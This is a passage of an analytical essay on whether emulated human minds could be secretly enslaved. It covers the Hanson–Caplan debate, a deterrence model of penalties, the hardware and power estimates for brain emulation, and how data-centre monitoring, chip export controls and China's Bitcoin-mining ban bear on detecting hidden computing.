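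Workers also know things that the boss does not, such as which cargo needs care or whether the crew should wait for better weather. To get them to act on what they know, the boss has to give them some discretion and let them gain from using it well, a gain economists call an information rent. Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to trace. These problems grow as jobs become more complex, which Hanson thinks is why slaveholders beat artisans and city slaves less, and paid them more, than field hands. Testing copies would show an owner how able a person is in general, but not whether a particular copy had made the right decision about a customer.

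Hanson also doubts that owners would want docile workers. In personality research, docility correlates mostly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and with lower openness. It also correlates with agreeableness, the only one of these traits that suggests better work in most jobs. However, his own reading on slave prices in the American South partly supports Caplan, because buyers paid more when the seller guaranteed that a slave would not run away.

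Hanson wrote in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Caplan answered that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. He thinks terror works even for complex tasks if workers cannot quit. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly and feared execution if they failed. But one project is not enough to tell how much of their effort came from fear. The scam centres of South-East Asia are probably better evidence for Caplan, because their captives have to deceive and persuade strangers, and their operators evidently make money from confinement and twelve-hour days.

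Fast emulations would be harder to supervise. In a comment on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey calculated that if a human checked on an ordinary emulated worker once a day, about three or four years would pass for the worker between checks. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The owner would have to leave day-to-day supervision to other emulations, who might sympathise with the workers. The owner could instead run the workers at human speed. Hanson expects hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed, so many slow copies would do the same work as fewer fast ones for about the same money. But the owner would then have more workers to watch.

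An owner might not need threats. He could save an emulation's state, run the same task twenty times from that point and keep the best result. One of Hanson's readers similarly asked why anyone would bother with torture when he could copy whichever emulations did best. But if the work is worth four times the hardware cost of a single run, an owner who runs every task more than four times loses money. It would be cheaper to run the tests once and start all later copies from the state that performed best. Such an emulation might begin each day rested and willing, but its owner would still be holding it unlawfully.

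### A historian corrects the history

Hanson based much of his answer on the economic history of slavery, which he reviewed in *The Future of Slavery*. He describes four arrangements. Under full control, as in mines and on plantations, the master decides almost everything and threatens pain. Under mixed control, which was more common in households and skilled trades, slaves decide many details of their work, seldom suffer pain and keep some of their earnings. A master can also convert ownership into a debt that the slave works off in a job of the slave's choosing, or free the slave for a ransom. Hanson thinks full control would suit only a few of the jobs emulations would do, and he writes that for typical jobs, "Debt should be good enough."

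He attributes the decline of slavery to moral censure, stronger states, fewer wars, better credit, greater wealth, automation and more complex jobs that are easier to sabotage. He names only two trends that favour slaveholders: it is getting easier to monitor people and to prevent their escape. Both would be easier still with emulations.

Hanson also concedes that owners would not run short of slaves. In the past most slaves were war captives, and their numbers usually dwindled until the next war. But if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive emulation could fill a whole sector of the economy. Under a ban, copying would help an owner avoid detection, because he would need to acquire a captive only once. A human trafficker has to recruit each victim, and each time a relative or a border guard may notice.

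The historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, admitted that he had no idea what an em was, but found several errors in the history. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the true share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also called "the sex story" overrated, saying that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Hansen replied that nobody knows the share, and that when Black interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10% said their father was white. Most enslaved people lived on plantations with at least 15 slaves, so even 1% or 2% could mean that a large proportion of slaveholders had fathered an enslaved child. Hanson had also seemed to equate slavery with indentured servitude, and Hansen knew of no historian who does so.

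Hanson had wondered whether failures in credit markets explained why Southern masters did not turn their slaves into debtors, though he thought it more likely that full control was especially productive on plantations. In his last correction, Hansen pointed to recent research on the South's well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves. Credit can therefore finance the spread of slavery as well as a slave's release.

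This makes the history less reassuring, though it doesn't refute Hanson's argument about complex work, since plantation labour was relatively simple and easy to watch. Hanson had written that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, but in South Carolina, where the law protected slavery and the crops suited it, they outnumbered free people.

Debt can be a harsh alternative too. Employers kept Thai fishers on their boats partly by claiming the men owed them money, and Hanson himself notes that most slavery today takes the form of debt bondage. An emulation that had to work off an invented debt under threat of deletion would be doing forced labour.

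### What the owner keeps

Hanson mostly asks which arrangement gets the most work done, but an owner cares about his own share. Caplan makes this point when he writes that a worker's threat to quit has "massive distributional effects". Suppose a free worker produces $100 a day and bargains for $80 of it, which leaves her employer $20. A slave who produces 40% less, or $60, and costs $10 to keep leaves her owner $50, more than twice what the employer kept.

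Where slavery is legal, a slave and her master could strike a bargain. She could offer him $60 a day for her freedom, earn $80 as a free worker, pay $10 for her own upkeep and keep the remaining $10. Both would be better off. Hanson expects inefficient slavery to turn into debt or ransom in this way.

A ban would make that bargain harder, because an owner who released an emulation for a share of its wages would have to trust it never to go to the police. He might feel safer keeping or deleting it. A state could reduce this danger by promising leniency to owners who came forward with every copy alive, but this would let some slaveholders off lightly.

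### When breaking the law would pay

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats offenders as people who weigh gains against risks. The legal encyclopedia on FindLaw expresses his rule in terms of expected utility: a person commits a crime if he expects to be better off than he would be by staying honest. For someone who cares only about the average result in money, and who keeps what he earned even if a court convicts him, the crime pays when

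g > p × f,

where g is the gain, p is the chance of punishment and f is the penalty, with any prison time converted into money.

The following figures are the author's own illustration, not an estimate. Suppose each hidden copy earns its owner $20,000 a year after costs, about twice the average profit from a person in forced labour today. Each year he has a 5% chance of conviction, and the penalty is worth $2 million to him. The expected penalty is then

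0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000 a year.

The owner's expected penalty is $100,000 a year, however many copies he holds. One copy earns him $20,000 a year, so it is not worth the risk. Five copies earn exactly enough to cover the expected penalty, and holding more than five is profitable. Fifty copies earn $1 million a year. With more than 100, he would make a profit even if a court convicted him every year.

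The penalty fails because it stays the same however many copies he holds. If the court instead imposes a penalty for each copy, the number of copies, n, appears on both sides:

n × g > p × n × f.

The number of copies cancels out, so the owner compares the gain from one copy with the expected penalty for one. At a 5% chance of conviction, any penalty above $400,000 per copy removes the expected profit, however many copies the owner runs.

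But an owner can't lose more than he has. If his fortune and freedom together are worth $10 million to him, his expected penalty can never exceed $500,000 a year, so holding more than 25 copies becomes profitable again. Raising the penalty to $2 million per copy would not help, because he would reach the $10 million limit at five copies instead of 25. Beyond that limit, only a higher chance of conviction can deter him. At a 50% chance, he would need more than 250 copies to profit.

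Setting the penalty per copy would also leave a loophole. One emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could do roughly the work of 1,000 ordinary copies, if the work suited a single fast mind. Its owner would gain $20 million a year but face an expected penalty of only $20,000 if the penalty were $400,000 per copy. A law could close this loophole by basing the penalty on how much time the emulations had experienced.

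A 5% chance of conviction is high compared with the rate for human forced labour. In Africa there was one conviction in 2025 for about every 4,400 people in forced labour. At that rate, a $2 million penalty has an expected cost of about $460 a year, so enslaving even a single copy would be profitable. The comparison is rough, since an offender with many victims is more likely to be convicted than this figure suggests.

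Rewards for informers might raise the chance of conviction. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulations, Chomanski (2022) suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. If the same rule covered human emulations, any technician who found an abused one would have a reason to report it. Chomanski acknowledges that people who profit from such lawsuits would have a financial interest in the abuse.

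Enforcement also costs money. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) summarises Becker's conclusion that society should spend only the amount that minimises its total losses, which leaves some crime unprevented. How much a government should spend on finding hidden emulations would depend on how seriously it took their suffering, which brings back Caplan's question about sympathy.

### If wages fall close to the cost of hardware

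An owner's gain from a copy is roughly the market value of its work minus the cost of running it. The low wages Hanson forecasts would therefore shrink the gain. The table continues the illustration, assuming that hardware costs $1,000 a year per copy and that the chance of conviction is 5%.

| Value of a copy's work per year | Gain after hardware | Copies needed to profit despite a fixed $2 million penalty | Penalty per copy that cancels the gain |
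|---|---|---|---|
| $21,000 | $20,000 | More than 5 | $400,000 |
| $4,000 | $3,000 | More than 33 | $60,000 |
| $1,100 | $100 | More than 1,000 | $2,000 |

Low wages make a penalty per copy much more effective. If the penalty is fixed, low wages mainly push owners towards larger operations. An owner in the bottom row would need more than $1 million worth of hardware a year to break even, and an operation of that size would be harder to hide.

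The middle row shows the top of Hanson's range, where wages are four times the cost of hardware. He is right that a gain of $3,000 is small compared with what a human professional earns, but every dollar the owner spends on hardware brings in four dollars' worth of work, and few legal businesses do as well. The profit nearly disappears only when wages are very close to cost. A reader of Overcoming Bias considered an extreme case in which emulations earn 0.1% more than they cost to run. Spending another 0.1% on monitoring a slave would then cancel the owner's profit.

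Hanson does not expect wages to fall this far until emulations of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs. The earliest emulations might earn far more than the cost of their hardware, if that hardware was affordable. The temptation to hold one unlawfully could therefore be strongest in the first years, when the police would have the least experience.

Laws that protected free emulations could make hidden ones more profitable. Gizmodo reported Hanson's view that a minimum wage would tempt businesspeople to use hidden copies of themselves, more so the further it rose above the market wage. He warned that preventing this might take draconian enforcement. If a minimum wage raised the price of lawful work from $4,000 to $10,000, an owner who sold a hidden copy's work at the higher price would gain $9,000 instead of $3,000, after $1,000 in costs.

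### Stolen scans and leftover backups

An unlawful owner could copy an existing emulation instead of scanning someone's brain. Chomanski quotes Anders Sandberg, who researches the ethics of emulation, as warning of "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". The victim may never find out, because copying a file leaves the original in place. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg also raised the possibility of bootleg minds and disputes over who owns a brain scan.

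The thief might well be the file's lawful holder. Suppose a court orders a company to release an emulation, and the company hands over the running program but keeps a backup. Hanson expects that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. At one copy every five minutes, an emulation that ran continuously for a year would leave about 105,000 copies, and the company would need to keep only one. The freed emulation could tell the court that backups had existed, but it would not know whether the company had deleted them all.

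In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft as a route to torture, slavery", and he thinks they would have many ways to prevent it. Caplan disputed his claim that good design can protect computers from theft. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson pointed to provably secure kernels and to systems that limit what each part of a computer may do. A kernel is the core program that controls the rest of the machine, and the proof shows that its code does what its designers specified. Such a kernel could help a free emulation keep intruders off its own hardware, but it would not stop a technician with legitimate access from taking a copy, or protect an emulation from the person who controls the machine.

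Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger of emulation depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take that time. They argue that publishing the technology would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively lean towards the view that these computers can be secured, and favour open research and free software.

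They were concerned with catastrophe and geopolitics rather than slavery, but computer security would matter as much to a captive emulation. If the software were free to download, anyone with a stolen scan and enough hardware could run it. Thieves who could also steal processing time would not have to pay for hardware. In the bottom row of the table, a copy's yearly gain would then rise from $100 to $1,100, and an owner would need only about 90 copies, instead of 1,000, to outweigh the fixed penalty. Low wages would then do much less to discourage slavery.

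A total ban on making emulations would not necessarily prevent theft. Chomanski warns that it could encourage black markets run by unscrupulous people. He also argues that laboratories would be hard to hide because making an emulation would take many staff and a lot of resources. That seems right for scanning a brain, but one person could copy an existing emulation's file.

### Owners who do not want money

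Some people might hold an emulation for reasons other than profit. Hanson suggested that people may have a "passion for domination" over creatures they do not respect, although Caplan thought profit was enough to explain why owners would want docile slaves. Chomanski assumes that most people are mainly self-interested but that a few enjoy making others suffer. One of Caplan's readers, Jan Mikkelsen, imagined a religion whose followers obtain a copy of someone they consider a sinner and torture it forever. An owner might also act out of love, as when a widower keeps his wife's emulation running after it has asked to leave.

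Such owners might want only one copy, so they would need far less hardware than someone trying to make a living from hidden workers. The expected penalty of $100,000 a year might deter some of them, but not those who think nobody will find out. Low wages would not deter them either, since they don't plan to sell the emulation's work. Cheaper hardware would make the crime easier to afford, since a cruel owner could keep a captive for less than $3 a day if the hardware cost $1,000 a year.

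## How much hardware a hidden emulation would need, and who could notice it

A captive emulation that cost $1,000 a year to run could be kept on a computer in a cupboard. Nobody knows whether emulations will ever be that cheap, because nobody knows how much computing a faithful one needs. Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Estimates for a human brain range from about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which one modern chip can deliver, to over 10³⁰, which is more than all the world's AI chips could deliver together.

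### Estimates by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, did not pick a single figure. They listed possible levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum states, and estimated the speed for most of them as

speed = number of parts × operations per part at each step × steps per second.

The coarsest model for which they give a figure groups neurons into populations of about a thousand and tracks each population's activity. Its 10¹³ connections each need 100 operations a second, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

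| What the program tracks | Speed for real time (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Single neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each small part of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| The same, with the cell's metabolites | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| The same, with its proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
| Where groups of proteins sit in the cell | 10³⁰ | 1 billion |

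Sandberg and Bostrom say these are order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The figure for neuron-level emulation may be ten times too low, since 10¹⁵ connections, each needing ten operations per step at 1,000 steps a second, would require 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap tended to expect that an emulation would have to track individual neurons, and perhaps their electrical state and chemistry. If they were right, the 10¹⁵ model is too coarse. Treating a thousand neurons as one might also lose what makes one person's memories different from another's, in which case the program would not emulate any particular person.

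The figure of 10¹⁵ also appears in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), but as an estimate of the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Carlsmith, who wanted to know when AI systems might do what people can do, consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation, and concluded in a summary for the foundation Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. A program could do an accountant's job as well as she does without having any of her memories. An emulation has to reproduce the way her brain does the job, however inefficient that is on a computer, so it could need far more computing power.

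*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, explicitly as a unit of comparison and not as a claim about emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues counted the operations needed to run two simplified brain models. One uses simple neurons that fire at a threshold, and the other gives each neuron five compartments and connections that change strength for short periods. They estimate that a mouse brain would run on a fairly small cluster of accelerators. They estimate that a human brain would need a very large one, but that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could run it. Colossus could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. One team has already used 14,000 chips for a network the size of a human brain.

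Neither model includes the lasting changes in connections that store new memories. An owner could not train such an emulation for a job, because it would not remember the training. A useful worker would therefore need more computing power than these models, unless better software made up the difference.

### From one chip to ten million

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose it draws a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more power. The table adds 30% for cooling, which is an assumed round figure.

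| Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Chips | Power for the chips | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 kW | 1.3 kW |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 MW |
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 100 MW | 130 MW |
| 10²² | 10 million | 10 GW | 13 GW |

The machine in the top row gives off as much heat as a small electric heater. The chips in the second row would fill a machine hall and use about as much power as a thousand American homes, which would be ordinary for a factory but not for a private house.

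The machine in the bottom row would be impossible to hide, and at present nobody could build it even openly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which presents a public database of large AI sites, put the total computing power delivered worldwide at the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s. One emulation at this level would use two-thirds of that. The 13 large American sites then in the database together had the equivalent of about 2.5 million.

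Nobody can yet say in general whether an owner could hide an emulation. It depends on what level of detail is enough, and the computing power needed differs by a factor of ten million across the plausible levels.

Newer chips reduce the hardware and power needed in every row. By late 2026, Nvidia was selling a more advanced line, Vera Rubin. If a new chip did ten times the arithmetic of an H100 for twice the power (round numbers, not Vera Rubin's specification), the 10¹⁸ emulation would need 100 chips and about 260 kW with cooling, and the 10²² emulation would need a million chips and 2.6 GW. After a few more generations like that, the hardware in the second row would fit in a garage, while the bottom row would still need a large data centre.

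Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that $1 million would buy enough speed for the single-neuron model by 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at their usual rate, or by 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. A think-tank report, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), mentions an order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, 1,000 chips cost $50 million. The chips were smuggled and probably carried a mark-up, but even at half the price, the 2019 forecast was much too optimistic.

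### Memory and the movement of data

Those chip counts cover only the arithmetic. The program must also keep the state of every connection in fast memory, and an H100 has about 80 gigabytes of it. The coarsest model in the roadmap needs 50 terabytes, which would take 625 chips, although one chip could do the arithmetic. The single-neuron model needs 8,000 terabytes, which would take 100,000 chips, compared with 1,000 for the arithmetic. Arithmetic requires more chips than memory does only at the level of electrical detail.

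El Capitan, an American supercomputer, shows the same imbalance. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is enough in theory for the single-neuron model. Its fast memory holds a little over 5,400 terabytes, about two-thirds of what that model requires.

Moving the data may be harder than storing it. If the coarsest model updates every connection 100 times a second, the chips have to read all 50 terabytes each time, or 5,000 terabytes a second. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so the emulation would need about 1,500 of them. Future chips may not solve the problem, because memory and the links between chips have improved more slowly than arithmetic. Over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the speed of the links.

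Better software could lower the totals further. In an event-driven program, the computer updates a connection only when a signal arrives, instead of at every step. Most neurons are silent most of the time, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this method can cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in large networks where many neurons fire at once, and detailed models of ion channels are hard to run this way because they change continuously.

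Special hardware exists for event-driven programs too. Intel's Hala Point system can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections, so the 10¹⁵ connections in the roadmap would require about 7,800 of these systems. This is not yet a practical way to hide an emulated person. But an emulation on such machines would need no AI accelerators, so a government that watched only accelerators would miss it.

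The emulation also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. At most levels of detail this is negligible compared with the computation for the brain, but at the coarsest it would add perhaps half as much again. An owner could save most of it by supplying a crude environment with only sight and sound. Sandberg and Bostrom think a human would probably find such a place confining or short of stimulation, and that convincing surroundings might matter for an emulation's long-term mental health. A captor who wanted to keep the machine small would therefore have a reason to treat the captive worse.

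### What a profitable captive could draw

An owner who wants to make money cannot spend more on a captive emulation than its work is worth, which limits how much power its hardware can draw. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a constant one-kilowatt load costs $876 a year. If a copy's work is worth $100,000 a year, the owner loses money on any copy that draws more than about 114 kW, even if the chips are free. If competition pushes the value of the work down to $4,000 a year, the limit is about 4.6 kW.

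Electricity for the 1,000-chip emulation, including cooling, would cost about $1.1 million a year. Its chips would cost $50 million, or $10 million a year over five years. Hardly any employee earns the combined $11 million a year, so almost nobody would enslave such an emulation for profit. By the time emulations became cheap enough to exploit, the hardware for each would also fit in an ordinary building.

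A profitable operation could still be noticeable. In the earlier illustration, where each copy did work worth $4,000 a year on hardware costing $1,000 a year, an owner needed more than 33 copies before the gain outweighed a fixed penalty. If the whole $1,000 went on electricity, those copies would together draw about 38 kW, roughly what a small supermarket or a large workshop might use. In the lowest-wage case, an owner needed over 1,000 copies and could draw more than a megawatt.

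Owners with other motives do not face this limit. A rich man who wanted to keep a particular person could pay for a thousand chips as he might for a yacht, and a government could pay for many more.

### Fast and slow minds

The table of chips assumes that an emulation lives at the speed of an ordinary person. The same hardware could run more copies slowly or fewer copies fast:

total speed = number of copies × pace × speed for one copy in real time.

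If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run at the speed of normal life (a pace of 1), a cluster with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could run 1,000 copies at that pace, 10,000 at a tenth of it, or one at 1,000 times it. This assumes that memory is not the limiting factor.

A captive emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 83 years, roughly a human lifetime, in one month of outside time. A month would be quick for police to investigate a tip in most forced-labour cases. Mabrouka, who escaped from slavery in eastern Mauritania, waited five years for her hearing, which a captive at this speed would experience as 5,000 years.

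Signal delays may also put such speed out of reach. Brain models typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A model running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain has to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so chips at opposite ends of a large hall could not exchange a signal within one step. Signals between cells in a real brain take longer than one step to arrive, which gives the program some extra time, but delays between chips would still limit the speed of a mind spread over thousands of them well before its owner ran out of computing power. A thousand separate copies, each on its own chip, would hardly need to communicate. Many copies at normal speed therefore seem a likelier form of hidden labour than one very fast mind.

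Slowing an emulation down could make it somewhat easier to hide, because it reduces the arithmetic and the movement of data, though not the amount of memory. At 40% of normal pace, the coarsest model could run on the 625 H100s needed to hold it in memory, instead of about 1,500. But even at a thousandth of normal pace, the single-neuron model would have to read its 8,000 terabytes once a second, which is far beyond a single chip. At that pace, an emulation would take about 2.7 years to live through a day. It would be useless as a worker, but a captor might accept that if he only wanted to possess the person. The captive would experience ten years as less than four days, so a slow investigation would do it much less harm.

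### What satellites and power companies can see

Very large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then studies satellite images, permits and company disclosures, according to its documentation. Satellite images show cooling equipment, and permits for gas turbines indicate how much electricity a site is expected to use. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI used such evidence to estimate that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws about 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion to build. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

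The survey works best where owners disclose what they build. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, includes only three Chinese sites among its 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Satellite images do not depend on owners' disclosures, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one independent check among several for future agreements on AI. But analysts have to know where to look, and a 1,000-chip machine would draw only about a five-hundredth as much power as Prometheus, in a building that might look like any other air-conditioned warehouse.

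A captive emulation could be held even at a publicly known site. If it ran on 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 accelerators, it would use 1% of the machines, and the building would look no different. Satellite images can help to find a data centre of that size, much as tracking data can point to a fishing boat that stays away from port, but they cannot show whether anyone is being held inside.

Power companies can detect smaller loads. They meter every customer, and anyone who wants several megawatts normally has to ask for a connection. In December 2026 President Trump signed a law on new data centres, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Federal regulators will require the centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand or build their own supply. The law is meant to protect other customers' bills, but the plans would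 also give officials a record of who intends to use a lot of power.

A single chip would be much harder to pick out. Running day and night, it would use about 950 kilowatt-hours a month with cooling, roughly doubling the consumption of a typical American home. A heated pool or an electric car can add several hundred. Power companies have some practice at spotting unusual loads because covert Bitcoin miners leave a similar trace, but a meter measures only how much electricity a customer uses. If an officer sought a warrant on that evidence, a great many innocent homes would fit the same description.

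### Who owns the chips, and who rents them

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A law on emulations could therefore reach most large computers by placing duties on these five companies.

If the other 29% is a share of the 15 million H100-equivalents, it comes to more than four million chips. That would be enough arithmetic for four million emulations at the coarsest level or about 4,000 at the single-neuron level, but not for even one at the level of electrical detail.

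Anyone who rents computing power leaves more traces than an owner. The cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It may not know what the program does, but a customer who ran 1,000 chips without a break for years and had no obvious business would stand out. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department brought in a rule that starts to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to clusters large enough to train advanced AI. Enforcing it will require providers to know more about their customers, but the rule doesn't cover what permitted customers may run, and it wouldn't help if the provider itself were the slaveholder.

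### What chip smuggling shows about keeping track

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so these chips are a useful test of whether officials can track computing hardware. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers extrapolated from cases reported in the press by simulating many possible outcomes, and they regard the result as uncertain in both directions. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

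Counting only processing speed, 140,000 H100s could run 140,000 emulations at the coarsest level or 140 at the single-neuron level. The memory requirement in the roadmap would cut the 140 to one. At the level of electrical detail, the chips would supply only 1.4% of the processing power one emulation needs. Smuggling on this scale would therefore matter a great deal for hidden emulations, but only if brains turn out to need little hardware to run.

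Nvidia disputes that smuggling is a serious problem. It told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with China's existing computing power, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That may be true for China's AI industry, but a few thousand untracked chips could be a serious gap in a law meant to protect individual captives. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

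The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of the controls, is small, with a total budget of $191 million in 2025. CNAS calculates that the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual spending on enforcing export controls. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, observed in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export.

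A slaveholder in a country without such restrictions could buy accelerators lawfully, and the seller would have no reason to remember him unless the order was very large. The American government was trying to stop the trade behind the smuggling figures, so it presumably knows less about ordinary domestic sales.

### Rules on where chips are

American lawmakers responded in May 2025 by introducing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some mechanism for tracking their location or keeping an inventory. A House committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,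 chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or an exchange of signals. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the signals work. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

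distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not that it is in a particular building.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November the company announced that some specialised cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify which chips they have and where the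 chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the software's coverage at more than 100,000 processors, which is probably around 1% of those in use.

That announcement weakens one of the objections in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025), that nobody could track chips in real time on a large scale. Part of the objection still holds, because a chip's location alone doesn't show who is using it. A processor in Singapore may be serving an American company or a front for a Chinese one. Location would be even less useful for finding emulations, because the captive's chips could be exactly at their declared location. The act would also apply only to chips sent abroad, so it would not cover a machine that an American bought and kept at home.

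The act also would not give officials a way to stop a chip they had traced. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's guide from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the act cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. The absence of a kill switch protects lawful owners from sabotage and government abuse. It would also protect captives, since switching off an unknown machine could stop the emulation that the police were trying to free.

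Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting. A court could perhaps bar a convicted slaveholder from running such chips. A person with no convictions would still get a licence, and the licence would not show what he ran.

Information about that is more likely to come from someone who works with the machines. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers and forbid employers to punish whistleblowers. Credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. Neither this kind of reward nor the lawsuits by outsiders that Chomanski suggests would work against an owner who kept one chip at home and employed no technician.

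## Banned computing that continued out of sight

No one has ever hidden an emulation, so nobody knows how often the police would find one. The closest direct evidence of how well people can hide what they do on private computers comes from other illegal uses. Miners of Bitcoin, a digital currency, have kept working in China despite a nationwide ban, and criminals have run websites that distribute videos of child sexual abuse.

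### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of payments to a public ledger. Their machines guess numbers until one guess meets a target, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Almost every guess fails, and the target gets harder to meet as more machines join, so miners run large numbers of specialised chips day and night, which uses a lot of power.

China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell sharply even before the government acted, from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021) in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown in May 2021, and provinces such as Qinghai followed in June, according to Blockworks. A blanket ban came in September (Forkast, 2022).

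*Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2022) gives the best-known figures on what happened next, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The figures are in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses per second. China's reported total fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September, the month of the blanket ban, it rose to 30.5 EH/s, 22.3% of the world total and second only to the United States. By January 2022 China's mining had risen by almost a third, to about 40 EH/s, though its share had slipped to 21.1% because the world total grew faster.

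### Why the zero was probably too low

The Cambridge researchers could not see the machines themselves. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the winnings, so each miner must stay connected to the pool over the internet. Four pools gave the researchers the rough locations of these connections, and they assumed that other miners were spread in the same way. The sample covered less than half of all mining and came mostly from pools that were once headquartered in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

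Miners can also disguise their location by sending their traffic through a computer in another country. In the data, 5% of the world's mining appeared to be in Germany and Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either.

They suspected that something similar explained the zero. Finding or building hidden sites for 30 EH/s within a month would have been very hard. More likely, many Chinese miners kept mining through the summer behind foreign addresses, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones again. Miners had a financial reason to switch back, because a distant relay slows their messages and a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing.

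Still, a large part of the shutdown was real. Nobody can hide mining from the world total, which follows from how fast the network adds batches to the ledger:

H ≈ D × 2³² / t,

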